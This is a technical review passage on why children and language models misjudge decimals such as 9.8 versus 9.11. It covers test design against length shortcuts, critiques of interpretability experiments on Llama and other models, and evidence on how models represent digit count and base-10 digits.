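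Steinle and Stacey (2003), in *Exploring the right, probing questions to uncover decimal misconceptions*, analysed 3,531 completed tests from pupils in Grades 5 to 10. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five pairs for four of the groups they identified:

| Pair, larger first | Read decimals as whole numbers | Longer is larger, except after a zero | Think tenths always beat hundredths | Compare decimals like reciprocals or negatives |
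|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 and 4.63 | 4% | 14% | 97% | 95% |
| 5.736 and 5.62 | 99% | 98% | 4% | 1% |
| 4.7 and 4.08 | 11% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| 17.353 and 17.35 | 99% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 100% | 98% | 90% | 10% |

The contrast exists partly because the researchers used these answers to define the groups. The scores before grouping are stronger evidence that pupils follow rules. Among the 2,331 tests with at least one error, 43% had all five pairs like 4.8 and 4.63 right, and 26% had all five wrong. Only 14% had two or three right, which is how most pupils would score if they were guessing.

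Different rules can produce the same total score. A pupil who reads the decimals as whole numbers should get 15 of the 24 pairs right. A pupil who thinks any number of tenths is larger than any number of hundredths should also get 15 right, but on a different set of pairs.

Stacey points out that pupils can get a perfect score without understanding what decimals mean, either by comparing digits from the left or by adding zeros and comparing the results as whole numbers. The test therefore overestimates how many pupils are experts. For a language model, though, either method would count as genuine comparison.

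The children's test can't be used unchanged on language models, because in none of its 24 pairs do counting the digits and reading them as a whole number favour different numbers. The distinction matters less in the classroom, but in a language model the two rules would indicate different internal causes.

The number of pairs needed also depends on how often the test-taker slips. Nicholson and colleagues calculate that a pupil who slips on 10% of pairs would still score high on a five-pair type 92% of the time. Their experts estimate the real rate at 1% to 2%, so a few pairs of each type are enough for most pupils. A language model's slip rate is not known in advance, which is another reason to use more pairs.

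### Scoring a shortcut-only solver

Before testing a model, the designer should run a simple program that compares the numbers only by length. On whole numbers, this program can score anywhere from 59% to about 99% depending on how the designer samples them, so a model's score means little without this baseline.

*SenseMath* includes such a check, although its shortcuts concern arithmetic rather than length. Its 4,800 multiple-choice questions come from 400 templates, each used at four number sizes and in three versions: one with a strong shortcut, one with a weak shortcut and a control with none. For example, 98 × 34 is easy to work out as 100 × 34 minus 2 × 34, while the control is 47 × 40. Zhuang and colleagues ran a program that applied the shortcuts without exact arithmetic. It scored at least 70% on the strong versions and about 25% on the controls, which is chance with four options.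 They also balanced the position of the correct option and chose wrong options that could not be ruled out by their last digits alone.

These scores show that the intended shortcuts fail on the controls, but a control can still allow a different shortcut. A person can solve the published example, 47 × 40, by working out 47 × 4 and adding a zero, even though the benchmark's own rule is that numbers in controls should not be divisible by 10.

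A control in *SenseMath* corresponds to a pair of equal length, where the length rule gives no answer and guessing scores 50%. A comparison test can also include conflict pairs, where the rule scores 0%. The table gives the expected scores of four simple solvers on a test set with equal numbers of pairs from the three length groups. It assumes that the numbers in every pair have the same whole-number part, different tenths digits and no zeros after the decimal point, and that in pairs of unequal length, one number has one decimal place and the other has two.

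| Solver | Longer is larger | Longer is smaller | Equal length | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-is-larger | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Shorter-is-larger | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Whole-number reading | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Tenths digit only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The set is balanced for length, but a solver that ignores every digit after the tenths still gets every pair right. Adding pairs that share a tenths digit, such as 9.47 and 9.423, would lower that solver's score. Accuracy should also be reported by group, because the longer-is-larger rule, its opposite and guessing all score about 50% overall.

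### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing a test set removes only the cues its designer knows about. *Learning to Learn a Language* removes the length cue altogether by comparing only three-digit numbers. Its experimental model reads one byte at a time, so equal digit counts also mean equal character and token counts. A second task is to determine whether the sum of two numbers is larger than a third number. The sum and the third number always have the same digit count. The third number is also larger than either addend, so comparing it with just one of them gives no information. Accuracy on this task fell from 93% to 62% as the sum and the third number got closer.

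Length can't explain that fall. But a test without length differences can't show whether the model would use length if it were available. Testing that requires conflict pairs.

Comparisons of three-digit numbers also leave the first digit as a cue. When one number is half the other, their first digits always differ, so a rule that compares only first digits would score 100%. The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* scored 97%. When the smaller number is 14/15 of the larger, the first digits match in about 65% of pairs, assuming the smaller number is equally likely to take any value that keeps both at three digits. If the rule guessed on those pairs, it would score 35% + 65% / 2, or about 68%, which matches the model's score. This doesn't prove that the model used only the first digit, and the experimenters may have drawn the pairs differently, but controlling for digit count can't rule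 out that shortcut. Pairs with the same first digit and a larger gap, such as 510 and 590, would help test for it.

Some cues become apparent only when researchers look at individual items. Steinle and Stacey expected pupils who think shorter decimals are larger to say that 0.5 is larger than 0.75. In one such group, 24% got this pair right, compared with 2% to 4% on the other pairs of that type. The researchers suggest that these pupils recognised the numbers as three quarters and a half, and they recommend dropping the pair from that group of items.

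Some apparent experts also seemed to compare decimals only up to two places and choose the longer number beyond that. Of the apparent experts who had made at least one error on the test, only 79% correctly compared the extra pair 0.04 and 0.038. A model could have a similar fallback, so a test needs conflict pairs with three or more decimal places as well as short ones like 9.8 and 9.11.

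## Errors on decimals of unequal length: 9.8 and 9.11

The error of ranking 9.11 above 9.8 or 9.9 became widely known in July 2024, after a Chinese television singing contest. In the 13 July episode of *Singer*, Sun Nan came third with 13.8% of the audience vote, just ahead of Chanté Moore with 13.11%. Some viewers complained that 13.11% was the larger share. In one online poll, 8% of 5,191 people agreed, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*.

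Other viewers asked chatbots, which often made the same mistake. The Chinese news outlet Yicai asked 12 leading models whether 9.9 or 9.11 was larger, and eight chose 9.11. The researcher Bill Yuchen Lin and the prompt engineer Riley Goodside drew attention to the problem on the social network X. The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all gave the wrong answer. Goodside argued that such errors shocked people because models had stopped making most other errors.

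All of these models are now old, and frontier models almost never get the question wrong. Even in 2024 the answers were unstable, so a single chatbot reply is weak evidence of how a model compares numbers. ByteDance's Doubao chose 9.11 in Yicai's test but gave the right answer in the tests The Star described. When Sixth Tone asked ChatGPT about 13.8 and 13.11, its answers seemed random.

### Rival explanations

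The longer-is-larger rule and whole-number reading both pick 9.11 over 9.8, so the error alone doesn't show which one a model used. Psychologists face the same ambiguity when a child says that 0.26 is larger than 0.8. As *Identifying distinct sources of whole number interference in children's decimal comparison* points out, the error could come from the extra digit or from the fact that 26 is larger than 8.

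A popular early explanation for these errors was that language models read the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers. Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, relayed a suggestion that the models had compared 11 with 9 instead of 0.11 with 0.9. A reply from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces, fits this explanation. The model wrote that both whole-number parts were 9 and that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, and it chose 9.11.

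The model wrote this reasoning before its final answer, so the mistaken step probably contributed to the error. But the researchers included this reply to show the advantage of a version they had trained to use a search engine and run code. One reply doesn't show how often Qwen reasons this way, and a model that answers without first writing out its reasoning may use a different method.

Other explanations involve text in which 9.11 comes after 9.8. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.8, 11 September is later than 8 September, and verse 11 of a Bible chapter comes after verse 8. A model that has seen many such sequences in training might apply their order to decimals.

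Whole-number reading produces the same order. A pupil described in the University of Melbourne's *Whole Number thinking* believes that the number after 4.9 is 4.10, which is true of software versions but not of decimals. These explanations therefore differ from whole-number reading mainly in where the habit comes from and which numbers should trigger it.

A model might also misread the question as one about versions or dates. If so, a clearer question should help. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reports that ChatGPT and Moonshot AI's Kimi switched to the right answer when users added "in terms of numerical value". However, Sixth Tone reports that most models in Yicai's test also corrected themselves when reporters challenged their first answers, so the second attempt may have helped more than the clarification.

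Newer models can make the opposite mistake. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, found that every model in a small test correctly answered which number was bigger. But when asked which *version* was bigger, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9, the older version. A model may therefore get the well-known question right partly because it tends to treat such numbers as decimals whatever the context.

The last-token explanation comes from a survey that Ni published in August 2026. In Llama 3, a single token holds all the digits after the point for decimals with up to three places, so comparing the final tokens gives the same answers as comparing those digits as whole numbers.

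The two explanations predict different answers for Qwen, which makes each digit a separate token. Comparing the last tokens, 8 and 1, would lead it to choose 9.8, which is correct. But Qwen2.5 compared 11 with 8 and chose 9.11. Last-token comparison can't explain that reply, although it might still explain errors in other models.

Ni also compared recent models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate on much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 did. Ni takes this as evidence that tokenizers cause such differences. But the three models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't show that the tokenizer is responsible.

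### Pairs that would tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict the same wrong answer for 9.8 and 9.11. The three-pair test described earlier separates the longer-is-larger rule from whole-number reading, and a few more pairs can separate the others. The table shows which number a model would call larger under each explanation, with "None" where the explanation doesn't cover the pair.

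| Explanation | 9.8 or 9.11 | 9.8 or 9.07 | 9.8 or 9.1123 | 32.8 or 32.11 | 200.8 or 200.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-is-larger | 9.11 | 9.07 | 9.1123 | 32.11 | 200.11 |
| Whole-number reading or version numbers | 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.1123 | 32.11 | 200.11 |
| Dates | 9.11 | 9.8 | None | None | None |
| Bible verses | 9.11 | 9.8 | None | 32.11 | None |
| Last tokens in Llama 3 | 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 32.11 | 200.11 |

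The shorter number is larger in all five pairs. Llama 3 splits 9.1123 into `9` `.` `112` `3`, so comparing last tokens means comparing 3 with 8. The number 32.8 can't be a date, whether the day or the month comes first, but it can be a Bible verse. A number with 200 before the decimal point can't be either, because no book of the Bible has 200 chapters.

If a model fails as often on pairs like 200.8 and 200.11 as on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, confusion with dates or Bible verses is unlikely to be the cause. If it fails only on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, those explanations become more plausible but not certain, because the two kinds of pair also differ in how often their numbers appear in training text.

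Changing the digits can't show whether a model is reading the decimals as version numbers or reading the digits after the point as whole numbers, but changing the wording of the question can. A question about 9.8 kg and 9.11 kg is clearly not about software. If a model still says 9.11 kg is larger, it probably hasn't mistaken the weights for version numbers, although sequences from its training text could still influence the answer.

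Sixth Tone found that ChatGPT seemed to do better when comparing 13.80 with 13.11 than when comparing 13.8 with 13.11. This improvement fits four explanations of the error, so it does not show which is correct. Adding the zero makes the lengths equal, so the longer-is-larger rule no longer leads to choosing 13.11. It also turns the 8 into 80, so whole-number reading, version order and last-token comparison all lead to choosing 13.80.

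Tests on people have a similar problem. *Decimal fraction representations are not distinct from natural number representations* reports that people compared 0.2 with 0.53 faster than they compared 0.23 with 0.5. In the slower pair, people would wrongly choose 0.23 either by reading the decimals as whole numbers (23 and 5) or by picking the number with more digits, so the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

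A design from research with college students avoids this problem by changing the whole numbers formed by the digits after the decimal point, while keeping the lengths and the true difference fixed. For a language model, suitable pairs would be 9.9 with 9.81 and 9.3 with 9.21. In both pairs, the true difference is 0.09 and the smaller number has one extra digit. But the decimal parts, read as whole numbers, differ by 72 in the first pair (81 and 9) and by 18 in the second (21 and 3). If the model leans more strongly towards the wrong answer in the first pair, and does so consistently across many such pairs, digit count can't be the reason.

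### Transluce's experiment with Bible-verse neurons

Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce tested the Bible-verse explanation in October 2024, using Llama 3.1 8B. Their tool, *Monitor*, shows which of a model's neurons (the individual units in its layers) are active on a piece of text and groups them by topic. When the model ranked 9.11 above 9.8, the active groups included neurons associated with the 11 September 2001 attacks and with Bible verses.

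The model correctly answered 55% of 1,280 questions that each paired a longer decimal with a shorter, larger one, such as 9.11 and 9.8. It scored 100% when both decimals had one digit after the point. Switching off 500 neurons tied to Bible verses raised accuracy on the 1,280 questions to 76%, while switching off random neurons left it between 54% and 57%.

The gain of 21 percentage points is about 270 more correct answers. With 1,280 independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points, so chance can't explain the gain. Switching off random neurons didn't have this effect, so switching off just any part of the model isn't enough. But many of the random neurons may have been inactive on these questions, which makes them a weak check on whether the link to Bible verses matters. A better control would be neurons that are equally active on the numbers but tied to another topic.

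The choice of questions is a bigger problem, because the longer decimal was always smaller. A model that always picked the shorter one would score 100%, so anything that pushes the model towards shorter numbers raises the score, even if the model gets no better at comparing values.

For example, suppose the model ignored the values and picked the longer decimal 45% of the time. It would score 55% on Transluce's questions and 45% on the same number of pairs like 9.2 and 9.35, where the longer decimal is larger. If switching off the neurons reduced its choice of the longer decimal to 24%, the scores would become 76% and 24%, but the average would stay at 50%. Adding the second kind of pair would therefore show whether the model had become better at comparing decimals.

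A higher score on these questions also doesn't show whether the longer-is-larger rule or whole-number reading was weakened, because weakening either would raise the score. Neurons that respond to Bible verses could contribute to whole-number reading more generally, since the verse number after the chapter is a whole number. A neuron's topic label describes the text on which it tends to be active, which may not be why it affects this task.

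A model that always followed the longer-is-larger rule would have scored 0%. Llama 3.1 8B correctly picked the shorter decimal in 55% of the questions, so it followed such a rule at most some of the time.

### Sandoval's experiments with prompt formats

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the instruction-tuned version of the same model answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" differently depending on the text around the question.

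| Prompt format | Text around the question | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Q:" before it and "A:" after it | 100% |
| Chat | Llama's standard markers for a user's message and the reply | 95% |
| Plain | "Answer:" after it | 0% |

The two numbers have the same digits and tokens in all three formats, so neither length nor tokenization alone can explain why the model failed in one format and succeeded in another. At most, the format could determine whether the model relies on length or tokenization.

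The error rates are less precise than they look. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring next token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time, apart from rare rounding effects. The 1,000 runs of each format are therefore close to a single observation, and they don't show how the model would handle other numbers.

This also makes the 95% figure for the chat format hard to explain, and Sandoval gives it as 100% elsewhere in the paper. An appendix reports error rates such as 85% and 95% for other models from ten runs each, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. Another appendix lists the question-and-answer prompt as the one that reliably works, which contradicts the main result. Even the basic comparison of formats needs to be replicated before others can rely on it.

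*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) finds that models represent numbers digit by digit and not as a single value. Sandoval suggests that this leads to errors like ranking 9.11 above 9.8. But digit representations could cause the error only if the model also lines up or combines the digits wrongly, because comparing decimals digit by digit from the left gives the right answer: 9.8 is larger because its tenths digit is 8 and that of 9.11 is 1.

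To find where the formats diverge, Sandoval looked at which next token each layer favoured. At layer 25 of 32, the token `9` became a leading candidate in the plain format but not in the question-and-answer format, where the leading candidate was "both". Sandoval treats `9` as the start of the correct answer, but 9.11 also starts with `9`, so the result may show only that the model begins its reply differently in the two formats.

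Sandoval then tried to repair the error with activation patching. Copying whole hidden states from the plain run into the question-and-answer run produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads at layer 10 changed the answer from 9.11 to 9.8, while the same change at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the other direction made the plain format fail.

These results suggest that information at layer 10 affects the answer, but not that the model compares the numbers there. The question-and-answer prompt begins with "Q:", which moves every word of the question to a later position. Sandoval matched the two runs by position, so the patch put values computed for one word at the position of another. The patch may have changed how the model handled the format, and the comparison may take place elsewhere.

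The paper's title refers to the further claim that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads at layer 10 are enough for the repair and that odd-numbered heads never work. The evidence is inconsistent. In one table, a single head has a success rate of 0%, but a figure shows every even-numbered head succeeding alone. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads.

The number of runs is also implausible. Sandoval reports testing every combination of even-numbered heads and every combination of odd-numbered heads, with 50 trials per combination. Each group has 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 combinations, so this would take about 6.6 million runs, but the paper gives a total of more than 3,000 trials and a computing time of four to five hours. The claim about even and odd heads is not reliable on this evidence.

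### Does a length rule explain the error?

Sandoval also tested four other pairs in which the longer number is smaller. Those results are more useful here than the thousand repetitions of one question.

| Pair, larger first | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Effect of the layer 10 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Repaired |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
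| 7.9 and 7.85 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | Nothing to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Not repaired |

The model failed on two of the five pairs in the question-and-answer format, and the patch repaired one of them. Sandoval describes the repair as working on four of the five pairs (80%), which makes sense only if that figure includes the three pairs the model had already answered correctly.

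Sandoval suggests that the patch failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because the tokenizer treats two-digit numbers differently. But Llama 3's tokenizer splits 10.11 into `10` `.` `11` and 9.11 into `9` `.` `11`, so both pairs have the same token structure.

A model that followed the longer-is-larger rule would have failed on all five pairs. So would one that read the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, since 12 is larger than 7, 85 is larger than 9 and 25 is larger than 4. Comparing last tokens would also have made Llama 3 fail on all five. Llama 3 made only two errors, even in the format that Sandoval chose because it produced the error. Five pairs are a small sample, but the results are evidence against all three as general rules for this model.

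The date explanation doesn't fit much better. 8.7 and 8.12 can both be dates, as can 3.4 and 3.25, and the model compared those pairs correctly. In both failures, the longer number ends in .11. The model may have learned something particular about that string, perhaps from text about 11 September, but two failures are too few to tell.

Sandoval also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states down into simpler features, and labelled one feature "length confusion". The labels describe when the features are active, and Sandoval acknowledges that no experiment tested whether the features cause the behaviour, so this label isn't evidence that the model counted digits.

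There is better evidence that unequal length at least contributes to the error. In Transluce's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B made no mistakes when both decimals had one digit after the point, so it could compare single digits. Its accuracy fell only when the lengths differed. However, whole-number reading could produce the same pattern, because when two decimals have the same whole-number part, it fails only if they have different numbers of decimal places. The model's errors could therefore depend on length even if it doesn't use digit count as a cue.

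A fuller test could compare 9.8 with every number from 9.10 to 9.79, in both orders and in all three prompt formats. The longer number is smaller in all 70 pairs. Errors on nearly all of them would support a general rule based on length or whole numbers, while errors concentrated on 9.11 would suggest an association with that number. To separate length from whole-number reading, the test would also need to compare 9.8 with the numbers from 9.01 to 9.07, where only the longer-is-larger rule gives the wrong answer.

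## How digit count and digit strings shape the representation of numbers

When a model compares two numbers, its hidden states could hold each number's magnitude, its string of digits, or both. Researchers can test this by measuring which numbers have similar hidden states. 100 should be closer to 99 than to 900 if the hidden states hold magnitudes, but closer to 900 if they hold strings, because 100 and 900 share their last two digits.

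The experiments in this section all used whole numbers, so they provide only indirect evidence about errors with decimals such as 9.8 and 9.11. They also used small or older models, and frontier models now make almost no errors on plain comparisons.

### Distances that follow magnitude

Psychologists have found three regularities in how quickly people pick the larger of two numbers:

- **Distance effect:** people are faster when the numbers are further apart, so 1 and 9 take less time than 1 and 2.
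- **Size effect:** when the difference is the same, people are faster with smaller numbers, so 1 and 2 take less time than 8 and 9.
- **Ratio effect:** people are faster when the larger number is a greater multiple of the smaller.

All three would follow if people placed numbers on a mental line with logarithmic spacing. On such a line, the gap between 1 and 2 is log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30, while the gap between 8 and 9 is about 0.05.

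Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the distance, size and ratio effects in six models with 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They had no reaction times to measure, so they assumed that two numbers with more similar hidden states would be harder to tell apart. On average, the expected curves fitted the similarities with an R² of 0.95 for distance, 0.65 for size and 0.79 for ratio, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers averaged the similarities of all pairs at the same distance before fitting the distance curve, which left only eight points, so individual pairs would fit less well.

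Digit count could not have produced these effects, because every number was between 1 and 9. But neighbouring numbers often appear together in text, as in "3 or 4", which could make their hidden states similar without any representation of size. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the same nine numbers into sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and counting order. The distance and ratio effects largely held across these uses in both BERT and the newer Qwen2.5-Math, but the size effect was uneven in Qwen2.5-Math.

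Over a wider range of numbers, digit count could also explain why representations appear to be ordered by value. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) projected hidden states onto a single line and checked whether the numbers fell in the right order. In five of six models, the rank correlation with the true order was between 0.93 and 0.97. However, they drew most of their numbers from narrow groups around powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1020. With four equally common digit counts, sorting numbers only by length and shuffling them within each length would give a correlation of about 0.94.

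As a control, they repeated the experiment with random strings of letters, which have a length but no value. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the letter strings also fell into order by length, with a correlation of 0.89. But the line explained more of the variation for numbers than for letters in every model, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to separate the effects of magnitude and digit count using 26 numbers from 1 to 1000. Log distance explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances between hidden states, and digit count explained 8% to 15%. Digit count is the base-10 logarithm rounded down, plus one, so the two measures overlap heavily over this range. Comparing numbers just below and just above a change in length is a better way to look for an effect of digit count.

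### A jump where the digit count changes

Cacioli's second study was on categorical perception. In psychology, this means that people perceive a continuous range as separate categories, so two items on opposite sides of a boundary seem more different than two equally distant items on the same side. Cacioli tested whether 9 and 10, or 95 and 105, are further apart in a model's hidden states than their values would suggest.

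The study used the same six models as Cacioli's comparison test described earlier. Cacioli placed the numbers from 4 to 20, and 13 numbers from 70 to 130, in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Cacioli averaged each number's hidden states over four sentences, then measured the distance between every pair of averages at each layer.

Cacioli compared these distances with two predictions:

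- **Log distance alone:** |log x − log y|
- **Log distance plus a jump:** |log x − log y| + 1 if the digit counts differ, and |log x − log y| if they match

With natural logarithms, the first predicted distance is 0.11 between 9 and 10 and 0.69 between 10 and 20. The second prediction raises the distance between 9 and 10 to 1.11, so 10 should be closer to 20 than to 9. In both ranges, the jump is large enough that any two numbers with different digit counts are further apart than any two with the same digit count.

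The second prediction had a higher rank correlation with the measured distances at every primary layer (roughly the second half of each model) in all six models. The table shows the average gain in correlation from adding the jump. The last column shows the gain when Cacioli put the jump at 150, where the digit count doesn't change.

| Model | Jump at 10 | Jump at 100 | Jump at 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
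| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 |

The small gains at 150 show that splitting a range of numbers at an arbitrary point doesn't improve the fit much. In a similar control at 15, adding a jump made the fit worse in every model.

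The gains at 100 are roughly 4 to 14 times those at 10, but the jump itself may not be that much larger. The numbers from 4 to 20 differ by a factor of up to five, and in the instruction-tuned Llama, log distance alone already reached a correlation of 0.92 at its best layer, which left little room for improvement. The numbers from 70 to 130 differ by a factor of less than two, and log distance alone reached only 0.44.

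Regression gives another estimate of the effect at 10. After accounting for log distance, a difference in digit count explained a further 5% of the variation in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 27% in Phi-3.5-mini, and the other models fell in between.

### Why Llama matters

Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi all use one more token for 10 than for 9, so a jump between 9 and 10 could come from token count. But Llama 3 uses a single token for each of 9, 10, 99 and 100, and it still shows a jump at both boundaries. The jump therefore doesn't require a change in token count.

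The results at 100 don't support Cacioli's suggestion that token count still amplifies the effect. Both versions of Llama gained more there than Mistral, Gemma and Qwen did, even though only Llama's token count stayed the same.

The evidence for a jump in Llama is also much stronger at 100 than at 10. In another control, Cacioli gave the models 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", and told them the order. Adding a jump at an arbitrary point in this sequence improved the fit by 0.012 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, about half the gain from a jump at 10. Order alone might therefore account for much of the small gain at 10, but not for the gain of 0.319 at 100.

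Llama receives only an ID for each of these numbers, so its input doesn't show that "100" has three characters and "99" has two. It must have learned the difference from how people use the numbers in text. Tokenization could still contribute to the jump. Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so the model has to allow for another digit after the token `100`, as in 1000, but not after `99`, which always ends a run of digits. This can't be the only cause, because Qwen doesn't group digits and shows a jump too.

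### Whether the jump affects answers

A jump in the hidden states does not necessarily change which number a model picks as larger. In Cacioli's comparison test, the models that could do the task made almost no errors, so there were few errors that the jump could explain.

The gap between the scores of the two answers was slightly wider when the numbers had different digit counts than when they had equal digit counts and the same log distance. It rose from 7.77 to 8.39 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, or 8%, and from 20.70 to 20.94 in Qwen2.5, or about 1%. Mistral and Gemma fell in between. The number with more digits was always larger in this test, so a model that used digit count as an extra cue would be more confident in the right answer.

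The difference was statistically significant only for pairs further apart in value. Cacioli found no reliable effect for the closest pairs, where an extra cue would be most useful.

Accuracy on such tests can also depend on the set-up. The Weber's law paper by Cacioli reports 50.0% accuracy for the same Mistral model on plain comparisons, because the model always chose the same position, but elsewhere reports nearly perfect accuracy on similar prompts. Small differences in Mistral's score gap therefore deserve some caution.

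To test whether the jump influences the gap, Cacioli trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B Instruct to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, then added a vector in the probe's direction while the model compared numbers. At layer 5 this widened the score gap by 0.62, while random directions changed it by about 0.01. At layer 8 it narrowed the gap by 0.24, and at layer 16 it had almost no effect.

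The change at layer 5 is about 8% of the model's usual gap, so it would rarely be enough to reverse an answer. It is also unclear whether the direction represents digit count. Between 4 and 20, the two-digit numbers are also the larger ones, so the probe may have found a direction for magnitude. Comparing it with random directions can't rule this out. A direction that separates 11 to 14 from 15 to 19 would be a more useful comparison, because those two groups differ in magnitude but not in length.

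The jump was clearest in the later layers, which had the least influence on the answer. Even a large, consistent jump in the hidden states is therefore weak evidence that a model chooses its answer by digit count.

Most of the models couldn't report the digit count. When Cacioli asked whether numbers had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer exactly at 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12. The other instruction-tuned models showed no clear switch, although their hidden states changed abruptly.

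### Round numbers and leading digits

Digit count changes at 10 and 100, but these are also round numbers, which people use more often than their neighbours. *Convergent Evolution* found that the frequencies of numbers in web text follow patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The researchers then trained a model on text with every number replaced by a random one, drawn according to the original frequencies. The same patterns appeared in the model's embeddings, so frequency alone can influence how a model represents numbers.

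Frequency is a less convincing explanation for the whole jump. If 100 stood out only because it is common, it should be far from both 95 and 105, but 95 and 105 should be no further apart than usual. A jump should instead separate all the two-digit numbers from all the three-digit ones. The number 150 is also round, and Cacioli found little sign of a jump there. Leaving 10 and 100 out of the analysis would be a simple way to check how much they contribute.

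The leading digit is a more serious alternative explanation for Cacioli's jump. Every number from 100 to 130 has a 1 in the hundreds place, while numbers below 100 have no hundreds digit. If a model represented each digit separately, the change in the hundreds digit would add the same distance to every pair that crosses 100. The result would look the same as Cacioli's jump, even if the model held no information about digit count.

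Neither control rules this out, because the numbers around 15 all share a tens digit and those around 150 all share a hundreds digit. A control at 200, using numbers from 170 to 230, would separate the two explanations, since the leading digit changes from 1 to 2 there but the digit count stays at three. Digit count would not be needed to explain the jump at 100 if the jump at 200 were equally large.

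### Digits in base 10

Levy and Geva provide independent evidence that models represent digits separately. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, they asked Llama 3 8B to pick the larger of two numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit.

| Digit that differs | Example | Difference in value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 121 and 125 | 1 to 9 | 94% |
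| Tens | 121 and 171 | 10 to 90 | 97% |
| Hundreds | 121 and 521 | 100 to 900 | 92% |

A model that compared approximate magnitudes should do best when the hundreds differ and worst when only the units differ, because those numbers are closest in value. Llama did slightly worse on the hundreds than on the units. This is hard to explain if its errors came from imprecise magnitudes, whereas a model that compares digits could make a mistake in any place.

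The test may also have included pairs of numbers with different lengths. The row totals match a set that includes pairs such as 21 and 121, where one number has no hundreds digit. If so, 810 of the 4,410 pairs in the hundreds row have different digit counts. Those pairs should have been easy for a model that used length. The model made 356 errors in that row, but the published accuracy doesn't show whether they were on pairs of equal or unequal length.

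The model's addition errors were also consistent with this. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For a sum of 833, an answer such as 823 or 633 was more likely than 834.

Levy and Geva then used probes to look for digits in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe mapped a hidden state to a point on a circle, with the ten digits spaced evenly around it like the hours on a clock, so that 9 is next to 0. One probe read the units, another the tens, and so on. For a digit t in base b, the target was the point

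(cos(2πt / b), sin(2πt / b)).

The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. In base 10, they recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over layers from the third onwards. In most other bases, they succeeded less than 20% of the time. Mistral's result is less surprising because it receives each digit as a separate token, whereas Llama must have learned from text which digits each of its tokens contains.

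A probe that read the whole number from a single circle was right less than 1% of the time. This doesn't rule out a representation of magnitude, because the circle had 2,000 positions and even a very close estimate would count as wrong. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* found that linear probes can read approximate magnitude from hidden states.

Later probes also recovered exact numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used a combination of waves to decode number embeddings almost perfectly in several models, although OLMo 2 32B did not fit the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found similar wave patterns in six models reading numbers in ordinary sentences. However, identifying the exact number a hidden state stands for is different from knowing its size. The digits 4, 1 and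 2 identify 412 completely, but a model still has to combine them in the right order to compare it with 358.

To test whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva changed one at a time inside the model. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar change based on a linear representation of the whole value worked less than 1% of the time.

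The digit representation therefore has some influence on what the model writes. But most attempts failed to give the exact number, and repeating a number is a different task from comparing two. Levy and Geva also acknowledge that the model could represent the same number in other ways, including by its magnitude.

### Similarity as numbers and as strings

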